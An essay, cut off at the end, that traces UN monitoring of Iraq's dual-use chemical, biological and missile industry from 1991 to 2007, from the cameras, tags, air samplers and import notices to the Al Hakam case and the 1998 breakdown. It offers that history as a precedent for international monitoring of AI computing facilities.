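# UN monitoring of Iraq's dual-use industry, 1991 to 2007, as a model for monitoring AI computing

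## The 1991 monitoring plan and how it worked

From 1991 to 2007 the United Nations had a mandate to monitor Iraqi factories and laboratories that had lawful uses but could also help to make chemical or biological weapons or long-range missiles. The Security Council created the mandate after a US-led coalition drove Iraqi forces out of Kuwait in the 1991 Gulf War. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) held it until 1999, followed by the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which the Council closed in June 2007. Researchers working on international AI agreements now propose to monitor data centres and chip factories in place, and the Iraqi system is a precedent for monitoring ordinary industry this way.

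The difficulty was dual-use items, which are equipment or materials that have lawful uses but could also serve a banned weapons programme. (UN documents call them "dual-purpose".) A fermenter can grow yeast or anthrax, and a corrosion-resistant reaction vessel can hold the ingredients of a pesticide or a nerve agent. Breweries, hospitals, refineries and fertiliser plants use such items, and Iraq could not have run a civilian economy without them. The Council therefore let Iraq keep most of this industry and sent inspectors to check how Iraq used it.

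### The ceasefire terms and Resolution 715

Resolution 687 of 3 April 1991 set the terms of the ceasefire. According to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, Iraq had to accept the destruction, removal or rendering harmless of its weapons of mass destruction, its ballistic missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. It had 15 days to declare what it held and where. The resolution also provided for ongoing monitoring and verification (OMV) to ensure that Iraq did not restart its weapons programmes. Iraq accepted on 6 April.

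Iraq had little choice but to accept monitoring. It had lost the Gulf War and had been under a general trade embargo since the UN Security Council passed Resolution 661 in 1990. Resolution 687 made the end of the oil embargo depend on Iraq's disarmament.

Six months later, in Resolution 715 of 11 October 1991, the UN Security Council approved two detailed monitoring plans, one for each body that would carry out the monitoring. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities around the world, was responsible for nuclear monitoring. UNSCOM covered chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles, and provided the IAEA with transport, expertise and information. UNSCOM also kept the power to name additional sites for inspection in all these fields, so inspectors were not limited to the sites Iraq listed.

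UNSCOM's *Plan for future ongoing monitoring and verification of Iraq's compliance* (United Nations, 1991) was a 32-page document with annexes that listed the items to be monitored. It gave inspectors immediate access to any site, whether Iraq had declared it or UNSCOM had chosen it. They could copy records, question staff, take samples, tag equipment and install instruments. The monitoring had no end date. The Security Council adopted the plan under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which made it binding on Iraq whether or not Iraq agreed.

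### Iraq's refusal and the dispute over cameras

That October, Iraq called the plans unlawful and said it was not ready to comply, according to a United Nations chronology. For the next two years UNSCOM could destroy weapons and visit sites connected with the old programmes, but it could not start full monitoring. It sent temporary teams to missile factories in 1993 and called this "interim monitoring".

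The quarrel reached a crisis that summer over UNSCOM's plan to install remote-controlled cameras at two rocket-engine test stands, Yawm al Azim and Al Rafah, to confirm that Iraq was testing nothing prohibited there. UNSCOM gave notice on 28 May, and its technicians arrived on 4 June. According to UNSCOM's account in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), Iraq replied on 8 June that the request belonged to matters still under discussion and asked for a postponement. UNSCOM then proposed a cruder substitute, sealing the essential equipment so that Iraq could not run a test without advance notice. Iraq refused the sealing team access as well. The inspectors left the country on 5 July, and Barkho reported in *UN inspectors warn Baghdad as they pull out* (1993) that Iraq would allow the cameras only if trade sanctions eased.

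UNSCOM's executive chairman, Rolf Ekéus, went to Baghdad later that month and reached a partial agreement. UNSCOM could install, test and maintain the cameras but not switch them on. In the meantime, inspectors could visit the stands whenever they wished, and Iraq would tell them of each rocket test in time for them to attend. Talks in New York in September did not settle the dispute. UNSCOM then said it would hold no further talks unless the cameras were switched on. Iraq gave way on 23 September, and the cameras began running two days later.

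Iraq and UNSCOM argued for four months over cameras at two test stands. UNSCOM explained in the United Nations' *Sixth report of the Executive Chairman of the Special Commission* (1993) that Iraq's real objection was to the order of events. Iraq wanted the Council to declare disarmament complete and lift the oil embargo before monitoring began, and cameras at the test stands would have meant that monitoring had already begun. Consent to Resolution 715 was one of the few things Iraq had left to bargain with, and Iraq had signalled that it would consent if it could be sure of a parallel move to lift the embargo. UNSCOM insisted on unconditional acceptance, and on 26 November 1993 Iraq accepted the resolution without any such promise. Tim Trevan, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, dated the improvement in Iraq's cooperation to the July visit.

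The acceptance immediately changed UNSCOM's work. UNSCOM had carried out 44 inspections in the previous 30 months. In the next ten months it carried out or began 29, and all but five of those served to set up the monitoring system, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1994).

### What the designers took for granted

UNSCOM explained the thinking behind the system in a January 1999 report that reviewed more than four years of operation. The system's planners had assumed that Iraq would cooperate and give full access. They had also assumed a verified baseline, meaning a checked account of everything Iraq had acquired and achieved in each banned programme, against which inspectors could judge later changes. They believed that Iraq had good reason to comply and much to lose from detection, and they expected the chance of catching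 a violation to grow the longer the system ran. The system was to expand or contract as circumstances required and to rely on a combination of techniques.

Inspectors needed the baseline to decide what to monitor. If they knew which production methods Iraq had mastered, they could concentrate on those inside the country and, at the border, look for things Iraq could not make for itself. An incomplete account of Iraq's past work would leave them unsure whether they were watching the right equipment. In April 1995 UNSCOM admitted to this doubt about biology, because Iraq had not accounted for its earlier biological programme.

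Because the planners expected disarmament to be completed, they asked the monitoring teams only to watch lawful industry for signs of misuse. Separate inspections searched for leftover weapons.

They also tried to be as unobtrusive as the task allowed. In the missile field, UNSCOM watched selected "check points" rather than everything. These were stages of production that certain critical components had to pass through before anyone could assemble a missile. One such point for liquid-fuelled missiles was the flow-forming machine that shapes sections of the combustion chamber, and one for solid-fuelled missiles was the chamber in which workers cast the motor. By counting components at some 50 of these points, inspectors could estimate how many complete missiles Iraq had built or could build, and could notice if parts went missing during production.

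UNSCOM thought the system could work without complete honesty from Iraq. In the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), it said that it had started from poor declarations before and had obtained the missing information through inspections. But it warned that it could give the Council no assurance if Iraq systematically blocked inspectors from sites. Inspectors lost access in 1998.

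### A pesticide plant under monitoring

A pesticide plant is a good example of how the parts of the monitoring plan worked. Many pesticides are organophosphorus compounds, the same chemical family as the nerve agents sarin and VX. In April 1995 UNSCOM judged that only two of the chemical sites it was monitoring could make banned items, and both formulated pesticides.

The process began with a declaration, Iraq's own report on the plant. Iraq had to renew its declarations every 15 January and 15 July, in formats that UNSCOM supplied. For a chemical plant, this meant listing the types, quantities and locations of listed chemicals, together with any listed equipment the plant had acquired. The missile declarations alone ran to about 1,000 pages each time. Some key biological sites also reported every month on things like staff numbers, research, and water and electricity use, so that inspectors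 could spot changes between the half-yearly reports. A declaration commits the state to a specific account. It proves nothing by itself, but inspectors can check it against what they find at the plant.

Next, a team of specialists carried out a baseline inspection of the plant to decide whether it needed monitoring, which equipment to tag and whether instruments would help. UNSCOM surveyed 57 chemical sites this way in 1994. Early in 1995 it added 17 universities, colleges and research institutes, and five military depots that might have stored chemical munitions.

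The results went into a site protocol, the working file on the plant. It held maps and diagrams, the reason for monitoring, earlier findings, and an assessment of what the plant could make if misused. It also set out how often to visit and what to examine. Postings in Baghdad usually lasted only three months, so the protocols also helped new inspectors, who could read what their predecessors had seen. UNSCOM kept revising the protocols as plants changed.

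At the pesticide plant the main question was whether anyone had altered the equipment. UNSCOM had concluded that no listed chemical site could make warfare agents without modifications, though several could make the precursor chemicals used to produce them. Inspectors therefore fixed tamper-proof tags to the critical pieces of equipment. Iraq had to give 30 days' notice before the plant moved a tagged vessel. UNSCOM's chemists in New York studied the proposal, and the team in Baghdad checked afterwards that the plant had followed it. The New York office approved most requests but turned down several because the new arrangement would have been directly usable for prohibited purposes. Inspectors can tell from a tag whether a vessel is in place and whether anyone has tampered with the tag, but not what has passed through the vessel.

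UNSCOM tagged Iraq's permitted short-range missiles for a different reason, to guard against secret modifications that would extend their range. In June 1994 one team tagged more than 1,300 missiles. Up to three times a year, UNSCOM chose as many as 10 per cent of them for Iraq to bring out for inspection. Even at the maximum rate, inspecting every missile would take more than three years, and UNSCOM thought it might need up to three years to discover changes to a small number of missiles.

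Cameras covered some of what happened between visits. At a chemical plant, they monitored selected equipment for changes in its layout or use. A typical installation had one or more cameras, sometimes with a sensor to trigger them, and a controller, recorder, power unit and radio transmitter. Time-lapse tape recorded the scene on site, and the radio link sent near-live pictures to Baghdad. Cameras were the main instrument in the missile field because an engine firing on a test stand is unmistakable on film. UNSCOM treated them as a secondary tool for monitoring fermenters, since film does not show which organism is growing inside.

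Air samplers gave inspectors information about a plant's chemistry that cameras could not. These computer-controlled devices collected traces of the chemicals the plant gave off. Every four weeks an inspector exchanged the sampler's magazine of samples and took the old one to the laboratory in Baghdad, which opened at the end of February 1995. Chemists there could detect compounds at a few parts per billion. But traces of a suspicious batch made the day after an exchange would sit in the magazine for almost four weeks before anyone analysed them.

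Tampering is an obvious way to defeat an air sampler, so UNSCOM never installed a sensor without a camera to watch it. The camera would record anyone who covered the intake or moved the device, and an attack on the camera would itself give inspectors a reason to visit the site.

Resident teams of inspectors lived in Baghdad and made most of their visits without telling Iraq the target in advance. The missile teams alone averaged 350 inspections a year. At each plant, inspectors compared the work in progress with what Iraq had declared, located the tagged equipment and questioned the staff. They also had the right to search documents and computers, though the missile teams did not use it regularly. Visits were the most flexible monitoring tool because inspectors could follow up on anything odd. But visits were brief, and long journeys made them less of a surprise. Inspectors could reach a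 chemical site in central Iraq in two to three hours, but one in the north or south took five or six.

UNSCOM also watched the plant from the air. An American U-2 had photographed Iraqi sites from high altitude since August 1991, helicopters had flown low over them since June 1992, and a French Mirage joined at medium altitude in June 1998. A series of photographs shows new buildings and altered layouts, and can reveal undeclared sites that might be worth inspecting, but it does not show what happens indoors. Helicopter flights gave little surprise because UNSCOM had to tell Iraq about 12 hours ahead which area they would cover, so it used the U-2 and the Mirage to scout unlisted sites.

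The last tool covered imports. Suppose the pesticide plant ordered a new reactor made of corrosion-resistant alloy, which Iraq could not produce. Under Resolution 1051 of 27 March 1996, Iraq and the government of the supplier's country each had to report the purchase before shipment. Each notice listed the supplier, the item, the end user and the expected date of dispatch. A joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit in New York received both notices, and inspectors in Iraq could then find the reactor, tag it and add it to the plant's inventory. Analysts could also use the notices to see when Iraq was buying more of a chemical than its civilian industry could plausibly use.

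Requiring both sides to report was the clever part, because if only one did, its report would reveal the other's omission. If neither reported, an inspector might still find the reactor. The UN Security Council's *Letter dated 7 December 1995* (1995), which sets out the mechanism's rules, provides for a "strong presumption" that Iraq had bought any unreported item for prohibited purposes, and UNSCOM could have it destroyed unless Iraq had an adequate explanation. In Resolution 1051, the UN Security Council left permission for imports to the committee that administered the sanctions, so the mechanism was not a licensing system. With the embargo still in force, most of the goods that passed through the mechanism came in under the humanitarian aid programme, so it never had to handle the trade of an open economy.

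### Why UNSCOM used all of them

UNSCOM wrote of its tools in April 1995 that "no one of these elements on its own would suffice to provide confidence." Each tool missed something, and the plan tried to cover the gap with another. Inspectors learned from an import notice to expect a reactor, used a tag to tie it to one place, saw on camera when it was running, and got some idea from an air sampler of what it was making. When they visited, they could ask the manager why. To cheat at a monitored plant, Iraq would have had to defeat several of these checks at once and keep its deceptions consistent with one another.

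That argument is strong for a site already on the list. An undeclared site had no tags, cameras or samplers, so monitoring depended on aerial photographs, intelligence from governments, tips from Iraqis abroad, and inspectors' right to arrive unannounced. UNSCOM knew this. It also held that instruments only supported the people who used them, writing in its 1999 report that "the essence of the system is the presence of knowledgeable inspectors".

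### Size and cost

The monitoring was based at the Baghdad Monitoring and Verification Centre, in a building that Iraq provided and helped to convert. The centre housed the resident inspectors, the camera control room, the laboratories, a clinic and the IAEA's nuclear team. The first missile inspectors started work there on 17 August 1994, and the first chemical team arrived on 2 October. Full biological monitoring began in April 1995. By then about 80 people worked at the centre.

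| Equipment | April 1995 | January 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras at missile sites | 41 at 15 sites | 74 at 15 sites |
| Cameras at chemical sites | 30 at 6 sites | 30 at 7 sites |
| Cameras at biological sites | 24 at 5 sites | no count published |
| Air samplers at chemical sites | 15 at 8 sites | 23 at 15 sites |

Staff at the centre could view 107 cameras, so the camera figures for 1995 are incomplete. Of the 24 cameras at biological sites, 16 were at Al Hakam, which Iraq had declared as an animal-feed plant.

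The number of sites grew faster than the amount of monitoring equipment. By January 1999 UNSCOM listed more than 300 sites. The chemical list had 166, of which Iraq had declared about 120 and UNSCOM had added the other 46. The missile list had about 80 and the biological list over 250, with many sites on more than one list. Most sites had no instruments, and inspectors visited them only occasionally. The resident chemical team had 12 to 14 members and needed about two months to visit every site on its list. A new inspector also needed about two months to learn the country's chemical industry, which left about a month of fully useful work in a three-month posting.

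UNSCOM's budget was small and insecure for a system of this reach. It projected costs of $25 million for 1995, and at the end of March it was still $13 million short. By 1999 it was spending around $35 million a year, with more than 200 long-term staff across Baghdad, Bahrain and New York and an average of 700 visiting experts a year. These sums exclude large contributions from governments, which paid the salaries of the people they lent, donated the cameras and laboratory instruments, and flew the U-2 and the Mirage free of charge. UNSCOM could not calculate the value of the flights because the governments that provided them had never told it what they cost.

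## What the monitoring detected and what it missed

Iraq built the Al Hakam factory, in the desert about 80 kilometres southwest of Baghdad, to make biological weapons, and produced thousands of litres of anthrax spores and botulinum toxin there before the 1991 war. Iraq said that the factory made a bacterial pesticide and single-cell protein, an animal-feed supplement grown from microbes. UNSCOM inspectors first visited in September 1991 and had installed 16 cameras there by April 1995. Iraq did not admit what the factory had made until July 1995.

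### Why cameras and visits were not enough

According to UNSCOM's *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), which enclosed its final reviews of disarmament and monitoring, Iraqi staff prepared for the first visit by cleaning all the equipment in August 1991 and rehearsing answers to likely questions. In September they showed the inspectors a fake laboratory. They also introduced an expert on single-cell protein as the plant's director. He later admitted that he had not been working on a single-cell protein project at the time. Over the following years the plant produced only token amounts of protein, mostly taken from brewery waste.

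When the cameras were installed, Iraq had made no anthrax at Al Hakam for about four years. Inspectors could watch the footage for signs that production had restarted, which made restarting riskier for Iraq. But the cameras could not show what had happened in 1990, and the inspectors had no earlier footage for comparison. *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling* (1996), a paper from the American weapons laboratory Sandia, agreed with UNSCOM that such equipment could not replace trained inspectors.

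Trained inspectors could also be wrong. Drawing on his service with UNSCOM, Tucker (1996) wrote in *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment* that many inspectors ruled out weapons production at Al Hakam because the plant lacked the safety barriers that Western factories would use to contain dangerous germs. They had assumed that Iraq would protect its workers as a Western government would. The chronology CBW Events describes an internal inspection report that cleared Al Hakam and three vaccine plants, which infuriated some team members and UNSCOM's analysts. One of the three, the foot-and-mouth vaccine institute at al Dawrah, later proved to be another of Iraq's main production sites.

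### What raised suspicion

Other specialists noticed features of Al Hakam that made little sense for an animal feed plant. The UN's April 1995 report described an elaborate system that filtered the air entering and leaving the animal house. Iraq said this was to stop animal diseases from spreading. A foreign supplier told UNSCOM that Iraq had ordered a similar system for the laboratory building, but Iraq denied this. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan, Iraq replied that it had lost that page.

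Iraq had also built the plant in secrecy. Iraq could show no public announcement of what would have been one of the largest single-cell protein plants in the world, and no foreign contractor had visited it. On the certificate for an imported fermenter, Iraq had named a different site and organisation as the user.

In 1989 Iraq bought a spray dryer, a machine that turns wet bacterial slurry into powder. Iraq said it had bought the dryer for a pesticide project at Salman Pak, its declared military research site, though Tucker placed it in the pesticide line at Al Hakam. The dryer's specifications did not fit pesticide production at either site. It could make particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, which stay in the air and reach deep into the lungs, whereas a pesticide has to settle on crops.

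UNSCOM also found gaps in Iraq's account of its staff. Iraq declared that only ten scientists had worked on its military biological research. Tucker recounts that UNSCOM noticed there were no middle managers between the senior officials and the technicians, and deduced that Iraq was hiding people. UNSCOM later identified more than 150 scientists and senior technicians.

Iraq had an answer for most of these findings individually, but it had much more trouble explaining its purchases of growth media, the nutrient mixtures laboratories use to grow bacteria.

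### The missing growth media

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it knew about Iraq's biological programme and tried to draw up a material balance, a comparison of what Iraq had acquired with what it had used, destroyed or still held. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war, this review strengthened the suspicion that Al Hakam was a weapons plant.

UNSCOM learned from foreign suppliers that Iraq had imported nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988. Iraq said that the media were for diagnostic tests in hospitals. Inspectors found about 22 tonnes in storage. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 0.2 tonnes of such media a year. The sum is short:

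- 39 tonnes imported − 22 tonnes found = 17 tonnes missing
- 17 tonnes ÷ 0.2 tonnes a year = 85 years of hospital demand

The hospitals used at most 0.2 tonnes of media a year, so the supply would have lasted them at least 85 years. The manufacturers guaranteed the media for only four or five years, in which time the hospitals could have used at most one tonne.

The packaging and contents also did not match hospital use. Hospitals buy growth media in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram because an opened pack spoils quickly, but this shipment came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. It left out the types that hospitals use most and consisted of types suitable for growing anthrax and botulinum bacteria.

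Iraq called the order a one-off mistake. It said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes of growth media to provincial hospitals, where rioters destroyed the media and the paperwork after the Gulf War. By this account, Iraq had sent none to regions without riots and had not resupplied the hospitals afterwards, although it still had tonnes of the same media in store. Iraq produced supporting documents and then admitted that it had "recreated" them.

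UNSCOM could tell from the material balance that lawful uses did not account for all the growth media Iraq had bought, but it could not tell which organism Iraq had grown, how much of it, or whether any had gone into weapons. In April 1995 it told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had bought the media for biological weapons and had used some of them for that purpose.

UNSCOM was much less successful when it used the same method to work out how much agent Iraq had made. After Iraq admitted the programme, it gave figures for media consumed that it had calculated backwards from its estimates of agent produced. UNSCOM found at least 600 kilograms of imports that Iraq had never declared. It also did not believe a story that thieves had taken media, including about 700 kilograms of the nutrient peptone, from a school. In January 1999 it still could not account for at least about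 2.2 tonnes of media across four types. The 520 kilograms of missing yeast extract alone would have been enough for about 26,000 litres of anthrax spores, three times what Iraq had declared. But the gap in the accounts did not prove that Iraq had a hidden stockpile, and searchers found none after the 2003 invasion.

### What the defection added

Judging by the order of events, UNSCOM deserves more credit for exposing Iraq's biological programme than it gets when the exposure is attributed to Hussein Kamel's defection. Kamel, a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995.

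By early 1995 UNSCOM's questions had reached the top of the Iraqi government. The Wilson Center's *Meeting between Saddam Hussein and His Security Council* (1995) documents a discussion on 5 February, mainly about the biological file and how Ekeus, UNSCOM's chairman, might interpret it. In March Iraq repeated the hospital story in a new declaration, which UNSCOM rejected in its April report. On 1 July, more than a month before the defection, Iraq admitted to Ekeus that it had produced biological agents on a large scale. A written declaration on 4 August named anthrax and botulinum toxin and identified Al Hakam as the production site. Iraq still denied trying to put either agent into weapons.

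Iraq dropped that denial after Hussein Kamel left. On 17 August it withdrew the new declaration and admitted that it had filled weapons with biological agents, later giving the totals as 157 aerial bombs and 25 missile warheads. It also disclosed further agents and sites. On 20 August it led Ekeus to 150 crates of documents at a chicken farm near Baghdad. Two days later Ekeus questioned Hussein Kamel in Amman for about three hours, according to UNSCOM's *Note for the File* (1995).

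UNSCOM (1995) reported in December that the new information had greatly sped up its work, which would otherwise have needed many more inspections and enquiries abroad. The crates were less useful on biology than on other subjects, and UNSCOM later judged the biological papers to be of low significance. Aerial photographs showed that someone had removed several shipping containers from the farm shortly before the handover.

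UNSCOM worked out for itself that Iraq had probably made biological agents, and forced Iraq to admit it. It learned that Iraq had filled weapons with these agents only after Hussein Kamel defected. Tucker suggests that UNSCOM's discoveries, which had caught senior Iraqi officials lying, may have worsened the tensions that led Kamel to defect.

The defection changed UNSCOM's views more on the subjects it had felt sure about than on those it had doubted. According to *'Good overall picture' provided of military weapons capabilities*, a summary of UNSCOM's report of 20 June 1995, UNSCOM believed that the remaining uncertainties about missiles and chemical weapons did not suggest that Iraq was trying to conceal banned programmes. Two months later it had to revise that view. In 1999 it admitted that Iraq had "very substantially misled" it for four years and had continued banned activities even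 under monitoring. It had generally reached its favourable conclusions by taking Iraq's declarations at face value. In biology, where the declarations were too poor to accept, it had investigated harder and come closer to the truth.

Inspectors had been visiting Al Hakam for almost five years when Iraqi workers demolished it in May and June 1996 while a 20-member UNSCOM team watched. The United Nations (1996) reported that the workers levelled every building and removed the water, sewage and electrical systems. They left the roads so that inspectors could return and check that nobody was rebuilding. UNSCOM also supervised the destruction of 22 tonnes of growth media.

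### Breaches while monitoring was under way

Al Hakam's weapons work ended before monitoring began, so the plant is a poor test of whether inspectors could catch new violations. Several later cases test this better.

The most serious case involved missiles. In 1995, when resident inspectors and cameras were already in place, Iraq imported gyroscopes to guide long-range missiles, along with accelerometers and test equipment. UNSCOM uncovered the imports late that year. Its analysts had studied how Iraq's intelligence service bought weapons parts before the war, because they thought it would keep using similar methods. The import-notification system did not yet exist, but Iraq was under a trade embargo and had to declare such items.

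Also in 1995, Iraq began to develop a plant for ammonium perchlorate, an ingredient of solid rocket fuel, without telling UNSCOM. Inspectors found a pilot plant early in 1996 when they visited a site that was not on their list. Iraq could lawfully make fuel for short-range missiles, so its offence was failing to declare the work.

UNSCOM learned of another project, J-1, only because Iraq admitted to it in 1995. Since the ceasefire, Iraqi engineers had secretly modified some SA-2 surface-to-air missiles to try to turn them into surface-to-surface ones. By Iraq's account, they had given up more than two years before the admission, and before resident inspectors arrived. UNSCOM knew that Iraq had tried to convert such missiles before the war, but in 1994 it chose not to tag the SA-2s, out of respect for Iraq's air-defence concerns. It tagged them in 1996, after Iraq's admission.

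The chemical and biological teams mostly found undeclared equipment. Iraq had taken 197 pieces of glass apparatus from its main chemical weapons plant and moved them around Baghdad in shipping containers until 1996. UNSCOM had them destroyed in 1997. Inspectors also caught Iraq moving chemical equipment without permission several times, and stopped it. In 1998 the biological teams found and tagged some 150 undeclared items in about six months. They also noticed that declarations sometimes differed from the originals kept at the sites, which suggests that someone had changed the figures on the way to UNSCOM. Most of these items may not have been part of a weapons programme, but each was missing from the inventory on which monitoring depended.

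UNSCOM found these cases through procurement analysis, site visits and Iraqi admissions rather than on film. This fits Tucker's 1996 argument that access to sites was necessary but seldom produced conclusive evidence at a dual-use plant, and that inspectors needed good intelligence to know where to go. He put great weight on interviewing the same scientists and managers repeatedly over several years, because inspectors could press them on every inconsistency. Short-notice visits helped because a violator who cleans up in a hurry is more likely to leave traces.

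Iraq spied on the inspectors to get more notice of their visits. Its agents bugged hotel rooms and offices, listened to UN radio traffic and infiltrated UNSCOM's staff in Baghdad. Tucker repeats a press account that when Hussein Kamel met Ekeus in Amman, he recognised the interpreter as one of his own spies. After 1992, surprise visits to suspected hiding places repeatedly found nothing. Tucker blamed leaks, and some sites did look freshly cleared. At others there may have been nothing left to find, since Iraq had secretly destroyed many of its weapons in July 1991. Inspectors could not easily tell which explanation applied to an empty building.

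### UNSCOM's own assessment

In its January 1999 report, UNSCOM set out what its system could and could not do. Its confidence varied greatly between the three fields.

| Field | What UNSCOM thought it could do | What it thought it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | Follow declared design, testing and production; detect changes to tagged missiles; detect home production of a large missile force | Reliably detect undeclared design work or small prototypes, even at listed sites; catch projects early; trace spending; find unreported imports in storage or at unlisted sites; detect work done abroad |
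| Chemical weapons | Check compliance at listed sites; detect the construction of new dual-use plants | Detect undeclared work elsewhere, except case by case; account for old munitions and equipment |
| Biological weapons | Deter misuse at sites under inspection | Give similar assurance about undeclared sites or leftovers from the old programme |

The differences came mainly from the scale of the work an inspector had to find. A missile force requires factories, engine tests and large numbers of parts, and Iraq could not hide all of that before a visit. A few engineers with drawings and one prototype could hide the evidence in the time it took a team to arrive. Even the production of biological agents could be done on a small scale. Iraq declared that it had made 2,200 litres of aflatoxin, a poison from mould, in small glass jars. UNSCOM doubted the figure, but the method needed nothing that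 would stand out in an aerial photograph.

More equipment would have closed only some of these gaps. To catch missile projects early, UNSCOM wanted to search documents and computers regularly at design offices and management headquarters. It thought tracing the money would require inspecting banks. If Iraq bought a complete missile force abroad, UNSCOM expected to depend largely on the supplier's government to report it.

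UNSCOM had some reason to emphasize the gaps, because it was arguing at the time for a system that might cost twice as much. But its record supports the assessment, since the gyroscopes were an unreported import and the perchlorate plant was a project in its early stages.

### How long a sample takes to find one missile

A simplified calculation shows why UNSCOM thought it might need up to three years to find a small number of altered missiles.

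Suppose that Iraq has altered one tagged missile, and that inspectors work at UNSCOM's maximum rate, checking a random 10 per cent of the stock three times a year. Each draw is independent, so they may pick the same missile again. The altered missile has a 90 per cent chance of escaping each draw. The chance that inspectors have picked it at least once is therefore:

- after one year (three draws): 1 − 0.9³ = 27 per cent
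- after three years (nine draws): 1 − 0.9⁹ = 61 per cent

On these assumptions, inspectors would still have a 39 per cent chance of missing a single altered missile after three years. If they never picked the same missile twice, they would cover 30 per cent of the stock in a year and 90 per cent in three, which is closer to UNSCOM's estimate. If a large stock contained five altered missiles, inspectors would have a 79 per cent chance of picking at least one within a year and a 99 per cent chance within three, even with independent draws. The method is therefore much better at detecting a force that Iraq could use in war than a single test model.

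This is an illustration, not UNSCOM's procedure. UNSCOM chose the missiles and gave Iraq the list ten days ahead, and Iraq decided where to present them. UNSCOM relied on the tags to make up for the long notice because it believed nobody could modify a missile without leaving signs on its tag.

By January 1999 UNSCOM had carried out 14 of these checks and found no banned modification, which is fair evidence about the missiles Iraq had declared. But the checks could not cover any missile Iraq had left off its list, and UNSCOM had not run special inspections to find out whether the list was complete.

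## How monitoring stopped, and what UNMOVIC changed

UNSCOM's monitoring teams worked until the day before they left Iraq for good. According to the United Nations, the missile team made about 100 inspections, the biological team 84 and the chemical team 57 between early October and 15 December 1998, despite losing some weeks to suspensions. They checked the tags on 249 missiles and inspected 213 tagged pieces of chemical equipment. They found undeclared items, including growth media and a fermenter control unit, but no banned activity. The dispute that ended their work was mostly about the search for old weapons, the trade sanctions and American influence over UNSCOM.

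### The crisis of 1997

In 1996, after learning how much Iraq had hidden, UNSCOM set up a section to study concealment. Its teams began asking to enter the premises of the Republican Guard and the security services, which UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons and documents. In September 1997 the teams reached the gates of three presidential sites. The Guard and the security services also protected Saddam Hussein, so Iraq treated the visits as a threat to the regime.

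On 29 October 1997 Iraq announced it would no longer accept Americans on the inspection teams, and two weeks later it expelled the Americans who were there. UNSCOM withdrew most of its other staff rather than let Iraq choose inspectors by nationality. Russia persuaded Iraq to back down, and the teams returned later in November.

During the dispute, UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, told the Security Council that Iraq had moved monitored equipment out of the cameras' view, and that someone appeared to have covered lenses and turned off lights. Iraq said it was protecting the equipment from an American attack. UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned*, a chapter of its 2007 history of the inspections, credits the cameras with showing Iraq evacuating equipment before an expected strike. But the pictures showed only that a machine was gone. Inspectors had to visit to find out where it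 was and what Iraq had done with it, and Iraq was blocking their visits.

In February 1998, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan settled the question of access to Iraq's presidential sites by signing an agreement in Baghdad that let inspectors enter with diplomats. The inspectors found no weapons at the sites.

### Iraq's case and UNSCOM's reply

On 2 June 1998 Iraq's foreign minister and two senior officials argued to members of the Security Council that most of UNSCOM's remaining questions were settled or irrelevant, or could move to the monitoring phase without harm (Al-Sahaf, Al-Saadi and al-Qaysi 1998, *Presentation of the Delegation of the Republic of Iraq*). For example, UNSCOM wanted the production records for engines that Iraq had tried to build for long-range missiles. Iraq said that the engines had never worked and that monitors already watched the factories that had made them, so any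 further questions need not delay the end of sanctions. The delegation also complained that two years of searching for hidden weapons had found nothing and that UNSCOM would not treat its list of questions as final, while 22 million Iraqis lived under the embargo.

In August Iraq went further and demanded that UNSCOM either prove Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM answered in its January 1999 review, which ambassadors Türk and van Walsum passed to the Council (*Letter Dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives*, 1999). The Council had required Iraq to disclose and UNSCOM to verify. UNSCOM thought reversing these duties would risk serious error because Iraq controlled the most important information.

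UNSCOM also had specific reasons to doubt Iraq's declarations. Laboratory tests had found breakdown products of VX on fragments of missile warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with a chemical agent. In July 1998 an inspector found a document indicating that Iraq had used about 6,000 fewer chemical bombs in the 1980s than it had declared. Iraqi officials took the document from the inspector and did not return it to UNSCOM.

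Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and records in 1991, which made it almost impossible to prove that it had no banned weapons left. UNMOVIC later called proving the negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Iraq also had reason to doubt that any answer it gave would end sanctions, because in March 1997 the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, had rejected the view that they should end once Iraq met its weapons obligations. The Security Council was split. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reported that, early in 1999, Russia, France and China wanted to lift sanctions and rely on monitoring to prevent rearmament, while the United States and Britain insisted on full disarmament first.

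### The suspensions of 1998

On 5 August 1998 Iraq stopped the search for old weapons but let monitoring continue. This was close to what it had asked for in June, and it worked badly. Iraq restricted which sites the chemical team could enter and objected to inspections on Fridays and holidays. In October it refused to give missile inspectors some test data because it judged them irrelevant to missile monitoring. On 31 October it ended the monitoring too.

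Butler withdrew the staff on 11 November. Three days later, facing air strikes, Iraq promised full cooperation, and the inspectors returned on 17 November. On 15 December Butler reported that Iraq had not kept its promise. It had supplied one of the many sets of documents UNSCOM had requested, and inspectors who waited 45 minutes to enter a "sensitive" site found it had been emptied. Butler pulled everyone out on 16 December. American and British air strikes began the same day, and Iraq never let UNSCOM back.

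The rest of the monitoring system stopped when the visits did. UNSCOM suspended its surveillance flights. Iraq sent no more import notices and did not submit the declaration due on 15 January 1999. The 1991 plan had relied on each tool to cover gaps in the others, but they failed together because nearly all of them depended on Iraq's cooperation.

Governments then had to guess what Iraq was doing. Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections* (2000) cited a CIA report that Iraq might be hiding up to 6,000 chemical weapons. That figure matches the unexplained discrepancy in the document Iraq had taken back, so a gap in the records of a war fought in the 1980s was now being treated as a possible stockpile.

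### Spying through UNSCOM

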